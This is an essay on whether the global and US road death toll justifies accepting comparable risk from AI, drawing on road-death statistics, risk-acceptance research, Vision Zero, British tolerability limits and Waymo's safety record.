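# Road traffic deaths as a precedent for how much risk society accepts from AI

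## The number of road deaths and the argument about AI drawn from it

Road traffic crashes kill more than a million people a year, and people keep driving. Writers on artificial intelligence use this fact in two ways. Some treat it as a precedent, arguing that if society tolerates so many deaths for the sake of the car, it should let driverless cars, and perhaps AI in general, cause some deaths in return for their benefits. Others treat it as a warning about how much harm remains after decades of regulation. Both arguments depend on how many people die in crashes each year, who they are, and what it means to "accept" their deaths.

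### The worldwide toll

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 1.16 million people died on the roads in 2025, according to its July press release, *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). This replaces its estimate of 1.19 million for 2021, which is still widely cited, including in WHO's May fact sheet, *Road traffic injuries* (2026). The other main estimate is higher, at 1.34 million deaths for 2023. It comes from the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a long-running research programme that estimates deaths and illness from hundreds of causes in every country, and appears in *Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries 1990–2023* (GBD 2023 Road Injuries Collaborators, 2026).

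The two-year difference in date explains little of that gap, most of which comes from method. Rich countries register nearly every death and its cause, but many poorer countries do not. *Improving Road Traffic Injury Statistics in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Mitra and Bhalla, 2023) explains that WHO and the GBD team each use their own statistical model to estimate the missing deaths. The GBD team starts from death registers, police records, censuses, surveys and "verbal autopsies", which are interviews about how a person died. It reassigns deaths whose recorded cause is too vague to use, then tests many models and combines the best performers into a weighted average. Where a country has little or no data, the model uses data from other countries and predictors such as the quality of health care and the share of vehicles with two wheels. A different choice at any of these steps changes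 the estimated toll.

The two estimates can differ greatly for a single country. *Assessing the economic cost of road traffic crashes in Saudi Arabia* gives WHO's estimate for the country as 6,735 deaths in 2021 and the GBD estimate as 21,316 in 2019; the country's own health ministry counted 5,754 in 2019. Mitra and Bhalla report that in many of the countries with the weakest road safety policies, WHO's estimate is more than five times the official number. The two global estimates are compatible, however, because WHO's 1.16 million lies within the GBD figure's 95% uncertainty interval of 1.04 to 1.58 million. That interval is too wide to support an argument that depends on the second decimal.

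Between 2011 and 2025, the road death rate, which reflects the average person's risk, fell by 21%, while the number of deaths fell by about 9%. Both figures appear in *WHO new data*, a version of WHO's release from the road safety charity iRAP. The difference reflects population growth of roughly 15% (0.91 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.15). The headline of WHO's release presents the 21% as a fall in deaths, although the text applies it to the death rate. Stobbe (2026), in *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%*, and Cullinan (2026), in *World Commits to Cut Traffic Deaths*, also reported it as a fall in deaths.

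### The toll in the United States

The figure of "about 40,000" US road deaths a year, which American writers often use, was fair for the early 2020s but is now out of date. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, publishes the number of deaths and the fatality rate, which in the US usually means deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The yearly figures below come from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). The last row comes from NHTSA's press release of 10 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

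| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2022 | 42,721 | 1.34 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |
| January–June 2026 (estimate) | 16,750 | 1.02 |

The half-year figure is 2.5% below the 17,175 deaths in the same months of 2025. More people die on US roads in the second half of the year, so doubling the figure would underestimate the toll for 2026. If the second half of 2026 matches that of 2025, the full-year toll will be about 36,200.

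NHTSA counts people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council, a non-profit group, counts deaths within 100 days and includes crashes on private roads and in driveways and parking lots. Its *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* therefore gives a higher figure for the same six months, 18,460 deaths, which is about a tenth more than NHTSA's.

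The recent decline has only brought the US back to about its 2019 level. The GBD collaborators found that the US death rate rose 13.2% from 2010 to 2023, making the US one of only six countries with a statistically significant increase. Pedestrian deaths accounted for most of the rise, and the collaborators cite research linking it to larger vehicles and changes in road design.

### Who dies

According to WHO, low- and middle-income countries have around 60% of the world's vehicles and 92% of its road deaths. More than half of the dead are pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The GBD collaborators found a similar pattern. Of the 1.34 million deaths in 2023, about 518,000 were occupants of motor vehicles, 401,000 were pedestrians and 319,000 were motorcyclists. Road injuries were the leading cause of death worldwide for people aged 10 to 39.

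High-income countries have the highest rate of road injuries in the GBD estimates, at 858 per 100,000 people a year against 559 in low-income countries. But the death rate in low-income countries is almost six times as high, at 43.8 per 100,000 against 7.5. That is roughly 8 deaths per 100 injuries in low-income countries and fewer than 1 in high-income ones. Part of this gap may exist because poor countries fail to record many non-fatal injuries. The GBD collaborators also point to fewer helmets and seat belts, faster traffic, slow ambulances and a shortage of trauma surgery.

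This matters for the comparison with AI because the phrase "society accepts road deaths for the benefits of cars" suggests that the same people get the benefits and run the risk. Many people do both, but a pedestrian in a country where few people own cars gets a much smaller share of the benefit, even if she depends on buses, ambulances and goods delivered by road.

### The risk to one person

A toll in the millions is hard to compare with anything else. Individual risk, one person's chance of dying from a given hazard in a year, is easier to use. It is the toll divided by the population, here about 8.2 billion for the world and 342 million for the US:

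- World, 2025: 1,160,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00014, or 1.4 in 10,000.
- US, 2025: 36,640 ÷ 342,000,000 ≈ 0.00011, or 1.1 in 10,000.

Roughly one person in 7,100 worldwide and one in 9,300 in the US dies on the road each year. At the current US rate, the risk over an 80-year life is a little under 1%.

These figures are averages over groups with very different risks. The GBD death rates, adjusted for age differences between populations, are about 4.4 in 10,000 a year in low-income countries and 0.75 in 10,000 in high-income ones. Anyone who wants to use the risk society accepts on the road as a benchmark for AI therefore has to choose which countries' rate to use. The rate is almost six times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones, and it would be odd to conclude that people in low-income countries should put up with six times as much danger from AI.

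### The argument from road deaths to AI

People who invoke the road toll in debates about AI rarely spell the argument out. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. Society accepts the road toll for the benefits of cars.
2. A machine should be allowed as much risk as society accepts from people for similar benefits.
3. AI's risks are of the same kind as road risk.
4. Therefore society should accept a comparable toll from AI.

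Premise 1 usually rests on revealed preference, which means inferring what people accept from what they do rather than what they say. People buy cars, and governments build roads for them. Speed limits are perhaps the clearest example. According to WHO, every 1% increase in average speed raises the risk of a fatal crash by 4%. So a government that sets a higher limit accepts more deaths in return for shorter journeys, whether or not it would describe the decision that way.

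Officials' statements, however, suggest that society does not accept road deaths. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, said in the July release that "All road deaths are preventable and none are acceptable." On the same day, 162 countries voted at the United Nations for a declaration that aims to halve road deaths and injuries by 2030. Only the US voted against it, and Cullinan reports that its delegate objected to the climate and urban policies in the text and did not defend the number of deaths. Many people also protested publicly against road deaths when cars first filled city streets.

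Behavior and official statements can both be good evidence here, because "accept" has two meanings. People tolerate a risk when they live with it, whether or not they have agreed to it or think it justified. They find a risk acceptable when they judge it to be justified, given its benefits and the alternatives. The existence of road deaths shows that people tolerate them, but a conclusion about what society *should* accept from AI requires the stronger claim that those deaths are justified. Suppose a town has lived for years beside a factory that pollutes its river, because the residents cannot afford to move and have failed to get the factory closed. Their tolerance does not justify letting a second factory pollute the river as much as the first. In the same way, people's tolerance of road deaths does not justify allowing similar risk from AI, unless there is also a reason to think the road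 deaths are justified.

Premise 2 is a demand for equal treatment, which is appealing because a death is no worse for the victim when software was steering. But the premise applies only "for similar benefits", so the comparison must cover benefits as well as deaths. It also matters whether the new deaths would replace existing ones. If driverless cars replaced all human drivers in the US and killed people at the present rate, the toll would stay at about 36,600. An AI system that gives medical advice or writes software does not take any driver off the road, so a comparable toll from it would add to the existing one and bring the total to more than 73,000. Those extra deaths would need a justification of their own, such as lives that the system saves elsewhere.

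Premise 3 extends the argument from driverless cars to AI in general. Road deaths come a few at a time, in separate crashes, and their yearly total is fairly predictable. In NHTSA's records, the largest year-to-year change in the US toll between 2014 and 2025 was a 10.8% rise in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a prediction based on the previous year's toll would have been off by about a tenth at most. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian fits this pattern, but a hazard that kills no one in most years and might kill a very large number of people in a single year does not, even if the long-run average is the same.

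The argument also differs from a prediction that often appears beside it, that society *will* accept deaths from AI. The co-chief executive of Waymo, the driverless-car company, has predicted that society will accept a death caused by a driverless car. People may get used to a harm they had good reason to refuse, so such a prediction can be true even if the argument fails. The reverse can happen if the public rejects a technology that would have saved lives on balance. The two claims also need different evidence. Surveys, sales and the public reaction to past crashes help show what people will accept. Whether they should accept it depends on what the benefits are, who gets them, whether a safer alternative exists and whether the people at risk had any say.

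### Suleyman's use of the comparison

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, instead uses the car to illustrate the limits of regulation. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar (2023) argue that the central problem with AI and synthetic biology is "containment", meaning keeping the ability to control a technology as it spreads. Chapter 13 discusses regulation, the most common answer to that problem, and includes the car among its examples. Regulation made driving much safer but could not eliminate crashes, pollution or sprawl. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that "we" have decided this is "an acceptable human cost, given the benefits", and they call that "we" "crucial".

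The passage sounds like premise 1, but Suleyman and Bhaskar do not claim that AI is owed a similar allowance. Their point about the "we" is that, besides laws, regulation takes norms, oversight, honest compliance, enforceable contracts and public support. Cars came under control in societies that could do all this, and Suleyman and Bhaskar doubt that states can do it again for technologies that move faster and cross borders. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt from the book, Suleyman (2023) responds to optimists who say that we have done it before, with cars, planes and medicines. "If only it were that simple," he writes. He considers regulation essential, but says it does not stop accidents or people with bad intentions, or remove countries' strategic reasons to race ahead.

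The death figures make the "we" harder to defend than the passage suggests. If 92% of the dead are in low- and middle-income countries and more than half were not in a car, then many of the people who bear the cost had little part in the decision. "We have decided" may describe a parliament that sets a speed limit. It is a poor description of a child who walks to school along a highway. (The book dates from 2023, so anyone who repeats its example today should take the toll from the newer estimates above.)

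A remark in chapter 12 bears on premise 3. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that people who dismiss the chance of catastrophe are ignoring the facts, since the subject is not "the proliferation of motorbikes or washing machines." Motorbikes are a poor example of a harmless technology, given that nearly a third of the people who die on the world's roads are motorcyclists. But the contrast still holds, because those hundreds of thousands of deaths a year happen in separate crashes, and no single rider can kill a million people. Suleyman worries that with AI and engineered pathogens, one accident or one attacker might do damage on that scale. If he is right, the deaths that still occur despite regulation could be far worse than those on the road, and a society's tolerance of road deaths doesn't show that it could tolerate them.

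## Whether society has accepted road deaths

The argument from road deaths to AI depends on the premise that society accepts road deaths. People plainly tolerate these deaths, but the argument holds only if they also find them acceptable. Researchers have disagreed since 1969 about whether people's behavior can show that they do.

### Reading acceptance from behavior

Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) makes the classic case for using a society's behavior to infer how much risk it accepts. Starr assumed that a society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, the death rate of a long-established technology is roughly the one society has chosen, and researchers can find it in accident statistics.

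Starr expressed risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit as a sum of money. He measured the benefit of an activity people chose by what they spent on it, and the benefit of one imposed on them by what it added to their income. Two of his results became well known. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so a technology twice as valuable could be about eight times as deadly and still be accepted.

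Starr singled out travel by car, along with flying, for "special comment", and driving fits badly into his division between voluntary and involuntary risks. A driver chooses the risk, but the pedestrian she hits did not, and a commuter with no bus has little real choice. Which class driving belongs to matters a great deal, because the two differ by a factor of 1,000.

Government decisions are better evidence that society accepts road deaths than drivers' behaviour is, because officials see the numbers before they decide. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy statement from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, values preventing one death at about £1 million. HSE took the figure from the transport department, which used it to appraise new roads. At that value, officials may decide not to build a safer junction that costs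 £5 million and would save one life. HSE stresses that the figure is not the worth of any real person's life, but an official who rejects the junction still knowingly accepts a likely death to save money.

Drivers' habits are harder to interpret, because people can choose only among the options they have. A nurse who lives 20 miles from her hospital will drive there whatever she thinks of the number of road deaths. She also cannot choose a safer road system alone. If she sells her car, she loses all of its convenience, and the danger from everyone else's cars hardly changes. Millions of people like her could prefer a society with fewer or slower cars, and the accident statistics would look the same.

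Otway and Cohen (1975), commenting on Starr's results in *Revealed Preferences*, noted that the alternative is to ask people. In *How safe is safe enough*, Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much risk would be acceptable from each. The participants generally considered current risks unacceptably high. They also saw little systematic relationship between how risky the items were and how much good they did. This is a problem for Starr, because a society that had balanced risk against benefit should reserve its largest risks for its largest benefits. The levels of risk that participants called acceptable, however, tended to be higher for more beneficial items. So they agreed with Starr that benefits can justify risk, but disagreed that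 society had balanced the two.

The study's 76 participants were members of a civic organization and don't represent the public. People can also call a risk too high without giving anything up to reduce it, and the same people might still oppose a lower speed limit. But the study undercuts the inference that people must think a risk is right if they live with it, because its participants objected to risks they lived with.

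### Calabresi's evil deity

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used a story to ask his students about trading lives for other benefits. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010) reprints his 1985 version. A deity offers society any gift it wants, however idealistic or greedy, as long as the gift does not save lives (a condition Calabresi later drops). In return, the deity will pick 1,000 young people at random each year to die horribly. Almost all the students refuse and are shocked at the question. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the car, which he said killed about 55,000 people a year.

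One reply is that the story makes the students think like central planners. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, suggests asking each person whether the convenience of cars is worth an extra 1 in 6,000 chance of dying each year, the average risk if 50,000 people die in a country of 300 million. Many people might say yes to that question. The deity's 1,000 deaths a year would be an even smaller risk, 1 in 342,000 among today's 342 million Americans, against about 1 in 9,300 from the road. But the number of deaths is the same whether it is presented as a total or as an individual risk, so anyone whose answer changed would be responding partly to the wording.

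The gift also differs from the car in important ways. The deity kills a fixed number of people on purpose, whereas nobody intends most road deaths, and slower traffic or sober drivers can prevent some of them. Cars also save some lives by carrying patients to hospital. Refusing the gift would leave everyone as they were, but giving up cars would strand people who have arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

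A student who refuses the gift and keeps her car may therefore be consistent, if she can say which difference matters and why. Her refusal suggests that she does not think convenience alone justifies deaths when someone offers the trade in advance. She might be wrong about the gift, so her refusal does not show that cars are unjustified, but it does make her driving poor evidence that she would have agreed to road deaths beforehand. Calabresi thought the conflict ran through all of accident law. Keating (2005) explains in *Pricelessness and Life* that Calabresi saw the law as committed both to the ideal that life is beyond price and to the practice of pricing it, because some accidents are "worth having".

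### Who agreed to the car

Americans were never asked whether they would accept road deaths in exchange for the car, but Cincinnati came close to voting on that question in 1923. After cars had killed many children in the city, angry residents put a measure on the ballot that would have required every car there to have a device limiting its speed to 25 miles per hour. Planetizen, a news site about city planning, recounts the episode and draws on the historian Peter Norton, who wrote *Fighting Traffic*. Norton found that in the early years of the car, public opinion sided with pedestrians, and the common law blamed the driver of the heavier vehicle for a collision.

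The car industry campaigned against the Cincinnati measure, and voters rejected it. The scare helped persuade the industry that it had to change how people thought about streets. Norton, in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, describes how Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that publicity about casualties could bring "almost unbearable restrictions". Hayes wanted residents to believe that streets were "made for vehicles to run upon." The campaign used the word "jaywalker" to cast people who crossed the street in the ordinary way as rule-breakers, and by 1930 the word applied to uses of the street that had once been beyond reproach. By then, as Norton wrote in a passage quoted in the University of Virginia's *Look both ways for cars before you cross the street* (2006), most people agreed "readily or grudgingly" that streets were chiefly for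 motor traffic.

If the public accepted road deaths "grudgingly," after an interested party spent the 1920s producing that acceptance, it is weaker evidence that the deaths were worth it. Starr cautioned more generally that "authorities or dogma" can distort how people come to accept involuntary risks. But Americans bought cars by the million, and Cincinnati's voters rejected a ballot measure to slow them down, so the history does not prove that cars were forced on an unwilling public. In Suleyman and Bhaskar's account, "we" decided the deaths were acceptable. Some people did decide this, but the children whose deaths led to the ballot measure had no vote.

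### A century of safety rules

Governments have long tried to reduce road deaths. The Harvard Crimson's *Report by Traffic Safety Commission Doubts* quotes a 1968 traffic safety report, which describes how public measures against car deaths "quickly reached vast proportions". American states began licensing drivers in the 1900s. Congress authorized federal safety standards for vehicles in 1966, and New York became the first state to require most drivers to wear seat belts in 1984. In 2000, Congress used highway funding to pressure every state to adopt a blood alcohol limit of 0.08%.

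*Highway safety 1979*, a federal report, credits the programs begun in 1966 with a 39% fall in deaths per mile. Americans drove 64% more miles over the same period, so the number of deaths barely changed (0.61 × 1.64 ≈ 1.00). No one chose that total, although a believer in revealed preference could say that Americans took the whole improvement as extra travel and none of it as fewer deaths. The total resulted from millions of separate decisions about where to live and how to get to work.

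Later evidence weakens Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. NHTSA estimates that federal vehicle standards cost just over $1 trillion between 1968 and 2019 and brought benefits worth $17.3 trillion, including the value of quality of life that would otherwise have been lost. Most of those benefits came after Starr published in 1969. If measures worth many times their cost were still available then, the death rate at the time was a poor guide to how much risk the benefits of cars could justify.

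### Whether people judge cars by a different standard

Some psychologists argue that people do accept the harms of driving, but only because they fail to judge them as they would judge other harms. *Motonormativity* (Walker, Tapp and Davis, 2023) named this bias and tested for it with a YouGov survey of 2,157 British adults in October 2016. About half rated five statements about driving, and the rest rated the same statements with a word or two changed. Seventy-five percent agreed that people should not smoke in crowded areas where others have to breathe the smoke, but only 17% agreed when the sentence was about driving and car fumes.

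Walker and colleagues found that 65% of men and 55% of women agreed that risk is a natural part of driving and that drivers have to accept they could be seriously injured. When the statement was about working instead, 38% of men and 25% of women agreed. People who did not drive regularly mostly answered like regular drivers, although more of them objected to car fumes (31% against 18%).

Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with 403 people in the United States. The table gives the share who agreed somewhat or strongly.

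| Statement, in brief | About driving | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| If someone leaves a car / belongings in the street, theft is their own fault | 1.9% | 36.4% |
| A delivery driver / chef may bend a few rules | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Anyone who drives / works must accept the risk of serious injury | 74.7% | 34.3% |
| People won't drive / drink less, so society must accept the consequences | 27.5% | 15.0% |
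| People shouldn't drive / smoke where others breathe the fumes | 19.6% | 93.6% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to whether society has accepted road deaths. Only about a quarter of Americans accepted the consequences of driving, and 55% disagreed, though acceptance was even lower for alcohol. Three quarters thought that drivers must accept the chance of being injured themselves. So a person can accept the risk of driving without agreeing that society should accept whatever harm driving causes.

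The paired questions are less comparable than they seem. Most jobs carry little risk of serious injury, so a respondent could reasonably answer differently about working and driving. Keeping cars out of every crowded area would also burden people far more than keeping cigarettes out. Walker and colleagues call the different answers about fumes "nonsensical" without accounting for that burden. They also acknowledge choosing questions that were likely to show a difference.

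A larger study, *Why do cars get a free ride* (Walker and te Brömmelstroet, 2025), gave more mixed results. It put both versions of five new or reused pairs to 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the UK and the US. The bias was weaker in the Netherlands, where cycling is common, which suggests that it depends on surroundings. But the five measures correlated only weakly with one another, and two showed the opposite bias. On one of those two, people were less inclined to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease, which suggests that they have not resigned themselves to traffic deaths.

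The same study may help explain why acceptance can look more complete than it is. Two thirds of the American respondents believed they supported travel without a car more than other people in their area did, and only 8% believed they supported it less. The sample was not representative, but such a wide gap suggests many people underestimate how many of their neighbors share their view. People who want slower traffic but think nobody else does are unlikely to ask for it.

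### Sweden's refusal of the premise

Sweden's parliament rejected the idea that road deaths are acceptable when it adopted Vision Zero in October 1997. The policy's long-term goal is that nobody should die or be seriously injured on the roads. Vision Zero assumes that people will make mistakes, and it makes those who design and run the road system responsible for keeping those mistakes from being fatal. Speed limits should therefore depend on what a human body can survive, which means about 30 km/h where cars might hit pedestrians and more where barriers separate oncoming traffic. Engineers have since installed steel cables down the middle of many rural roads to prevent head-on crashes.

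Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997, or about 6.1 per 100,000 people. In 2024 it had about 210, or 2.0 per 100,000. Over the same years the US rate fell from 15.7 to 11.5. At Sweden's 2024 rate, about 6,800 Americans would have died on the road that year instead of 39,254.

Policy explains only part of that difference. Americans drive roughly twice as far per person, and Sweden was already much safer in 1997. But the US death rate per mile is roughly three times Sweden's, so distance does not account for some 26,000 US deaths a year. Much of the remainder is due to speeds, road layouts, vehicles and drunk driving, which governments can change, though slowly. Distance is partly a choice too, since planners decide how far homes are from shops. It is less clear how much of Sweden's progress Vision Zero caused. Other rich countries also cut deaths in those years, and Sweden badly missed its first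 target of halving deaths by 2007.

Sweden still has fast motorways and tolerates about 200 road deaths a year, but its parliament has refused to call them acceptable, which gives officials a practical reason to keep reducing a number that is already low. The comparison also shows that the American death toll is not simply an unavoidable result of having cars, since Swedes have cars too.

### The British limits on tolerable risk

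Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has put numbers on the distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. Its report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) states that "'Tolerability' does not mean 'acceptability'." In HSE's sense, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is". HSE's "tolerable" is stricter than the everyday word because it excludes risks that people endure only because they can't escape them.

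HSE sorts industrial risks into three regions. In all but exceptional cases, it rules out risks in the top region whatever their benefits. It regards those in the bottom region as broadly acceptable. A company may impose a risk in the middle region only if it has made that risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking further precautions unless their cost is out of proportion to the safety gained. HSE treats its figures as guidelines. In June 2025, it confirmed that it did not intend to change the principles.

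| What the figure applies to | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Death of a worker: upper limit | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public: upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, new nuclear power station: benchmark | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of anyone: boundary of "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A single accident that kills 50 or more people: upper limit | 1 in 5,000 |

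The last row limits the chance of an event, not one person's chance of dying. HSE based it on a group of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those sites barely tolerable after improvements. HSE allows fewer expected deaths when they would happen all at once. At the limit, an accident that kills 50 people has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, which gives 0.01 expected deaths a year (50 ÷ 5,000). If a plant has 1,000 neighbors and each faces the individual limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, the expected deaths are 0.1 a year, ten times as many. HSE applies the limit for accidents directly only to major industrial sites, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

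HSE set the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public by taking the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accept, 1 in 1,000, and dividing it by ten for people who had not chosen the risk. The result matched Britain's traffic risk only "as it happens", in HSE's words. Traffic risk has since fallen well below the limit. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on British roads when HSE wrote, compared with 1,752 in 2019, or about 1 in 37,000 people.

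The average American's risk on the road, about 1 in 9,300 a year, is still slightly above HSE's limit. The comparison is loose, since Americans choose part of that risk, and HSE has always recognized that people take larger risks for themselves than they will let others impose. But HSE's limit applies to the people most at risk from a plant, and many Americans face far more road risk than the average. A British factory that exposed its neighbors to half the average American's road risk would be below the limit, but its owners would still have to show that they could not reasonably make it safer.

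## Whether driverless cars should meet a stricter standard than human drivers

The argument's second premise is that society should allow a machine as much risk as it accepts from people for similar benefits. Driverless cars are the best test of this premise because they do the same job as human drivers and their makers must report their crashes. For driverless cars, the premise becomes a standard called positive risk balance, which requires a car to cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Asking for more is a double standard, because it demands more safety from a machine than from a person doing the same task. A double standard may still be reasonable if machines' errors differ from people's in ways that matter.

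### The case for cars that are only slightly safer

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for introducing driverless cars early in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a study for the research institute RAND. They compared allowing the cars on the market once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* describes a model with 500 scenarios, which varied how people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve. According to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions in the short term and under all of them in the long term. In some scenarios, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

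Little of that benefit comes from the initial 10% improvement in safety. If every car in the United States became 10% safer overnight, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year at the 2025 toll, or 110,000 over 30 years. The larger estimates of lives saved depend on the cars becoming much safer after release and on early release speeding up that improvement. If a company stopped improving its cars once they were on sale, or if early crashes turned the public against them, much of the projected gain would disappear.

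Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that the double standard is already costing lives. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Robotaxis run by Waymo stopped at dark intersections because requests for confirmation came in faster than its remote staff could answer them. The stalled cars made the news, although nobody was hurt. The roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes on an average day did not. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out at about 100 a day, which hardly weakens the point.)

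### What the public asks for

People want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed about 500 people in China and concluded that the public would tolerate the cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Slotkin attributes such demands to illusory superiority, the belief of nearly every driver that she is better than average. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, also link extreme safety demands to this belief, and to a general distrust of algorithms.

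Most drivers can be safer than average, because a small number of dangerous drivers raise the average risk. Suppose nine drivers in ten each carry one unit of risk and the tenth, who drives drunk, carries ten. The average is 1.9 units, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A driverless car that matched the average would nearly double the risk to each of those nine. Some drivers wrongly believe they are among the nine, but a sober and careful driver has good reason to ask for a car that is much safer than average.

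In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, cites an early 2025 survey by the motoring organization AAA in which a majority of people were afraid of the technology. He doubts that familiarity and education will remove this fear, because he thinks part of it is justified.

At a conference in October 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to suppose that robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall but that a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. Asked whether society would accept a death potentially caused by a robot, she replied, "I think that society will," according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was making sure society holds companies to a high enough bar, and that Waymo plans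 for "when" a fatal crash happens, not "whether".

The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, suggests that acceptance of driverless cars depends on more than the number of deaths. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. She survived, but California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials concluded that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

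### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo publishes the most detailed record of any driverless-car company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The table compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
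|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The human figures come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates, and they leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about a third of them. It does not adjust for the time of day.

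Koopman objects that comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers can set a new robotaxi full of safety equipment against a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims that partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so newer equipment explains little of the difference. The study did not separate out drunk or distracted drivers, but a robotaxi that replaces one of them still prevents crashes, which is what positive risk balance measures.

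Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. But its overall crash rate was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that federal data are too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, because companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, but no one can calculate a crash rate for companies that don't.

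Human drivers seem to cause most of the serious crashes that involve Waymos. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 crashes from February to August 2025 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo was not moving, and in another 7 someone hit it from behind.

### Why the record on deaths is weaker

At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would produce about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. This estimate is rough, partly because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. The national rate also counts a death once even if two cars crashed, whereas Waymo's method counts each car involved. Since the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the human figure comparable to Waymo's fatal crashes could be as high as five.

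Two fatal crashes involved Waymos during that period. If the expected number is three, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 42% of the time by luck. If it is five, the chance is about 12%. Researchers usually want that chance below 5% before they rule out luck. If three were expected, even a fleet with no fatal crashes would barely have met that threshold, because the chance of having none is about 5%. For this reason, Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths.

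This is also a problem for RAND's policy, because proving from deaths alone that a fleet is 10% safer than human drivers would take roughly 30 billion miles, more than 100 times Waymo's total. According to RAND's news release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), proving safety through test driving before deployment would take decades or longer. Regulators therefore have to infer the risk of death from injuries and simulations. That is sensible when the difference in injuries is as large as Waymo's, but a car that avoids ordinary collisions could still have a rare, fatal fault.

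*Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026) lists three fatal crashes through August 2026, the third after Waymo's June cutoff. No investigation has established that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

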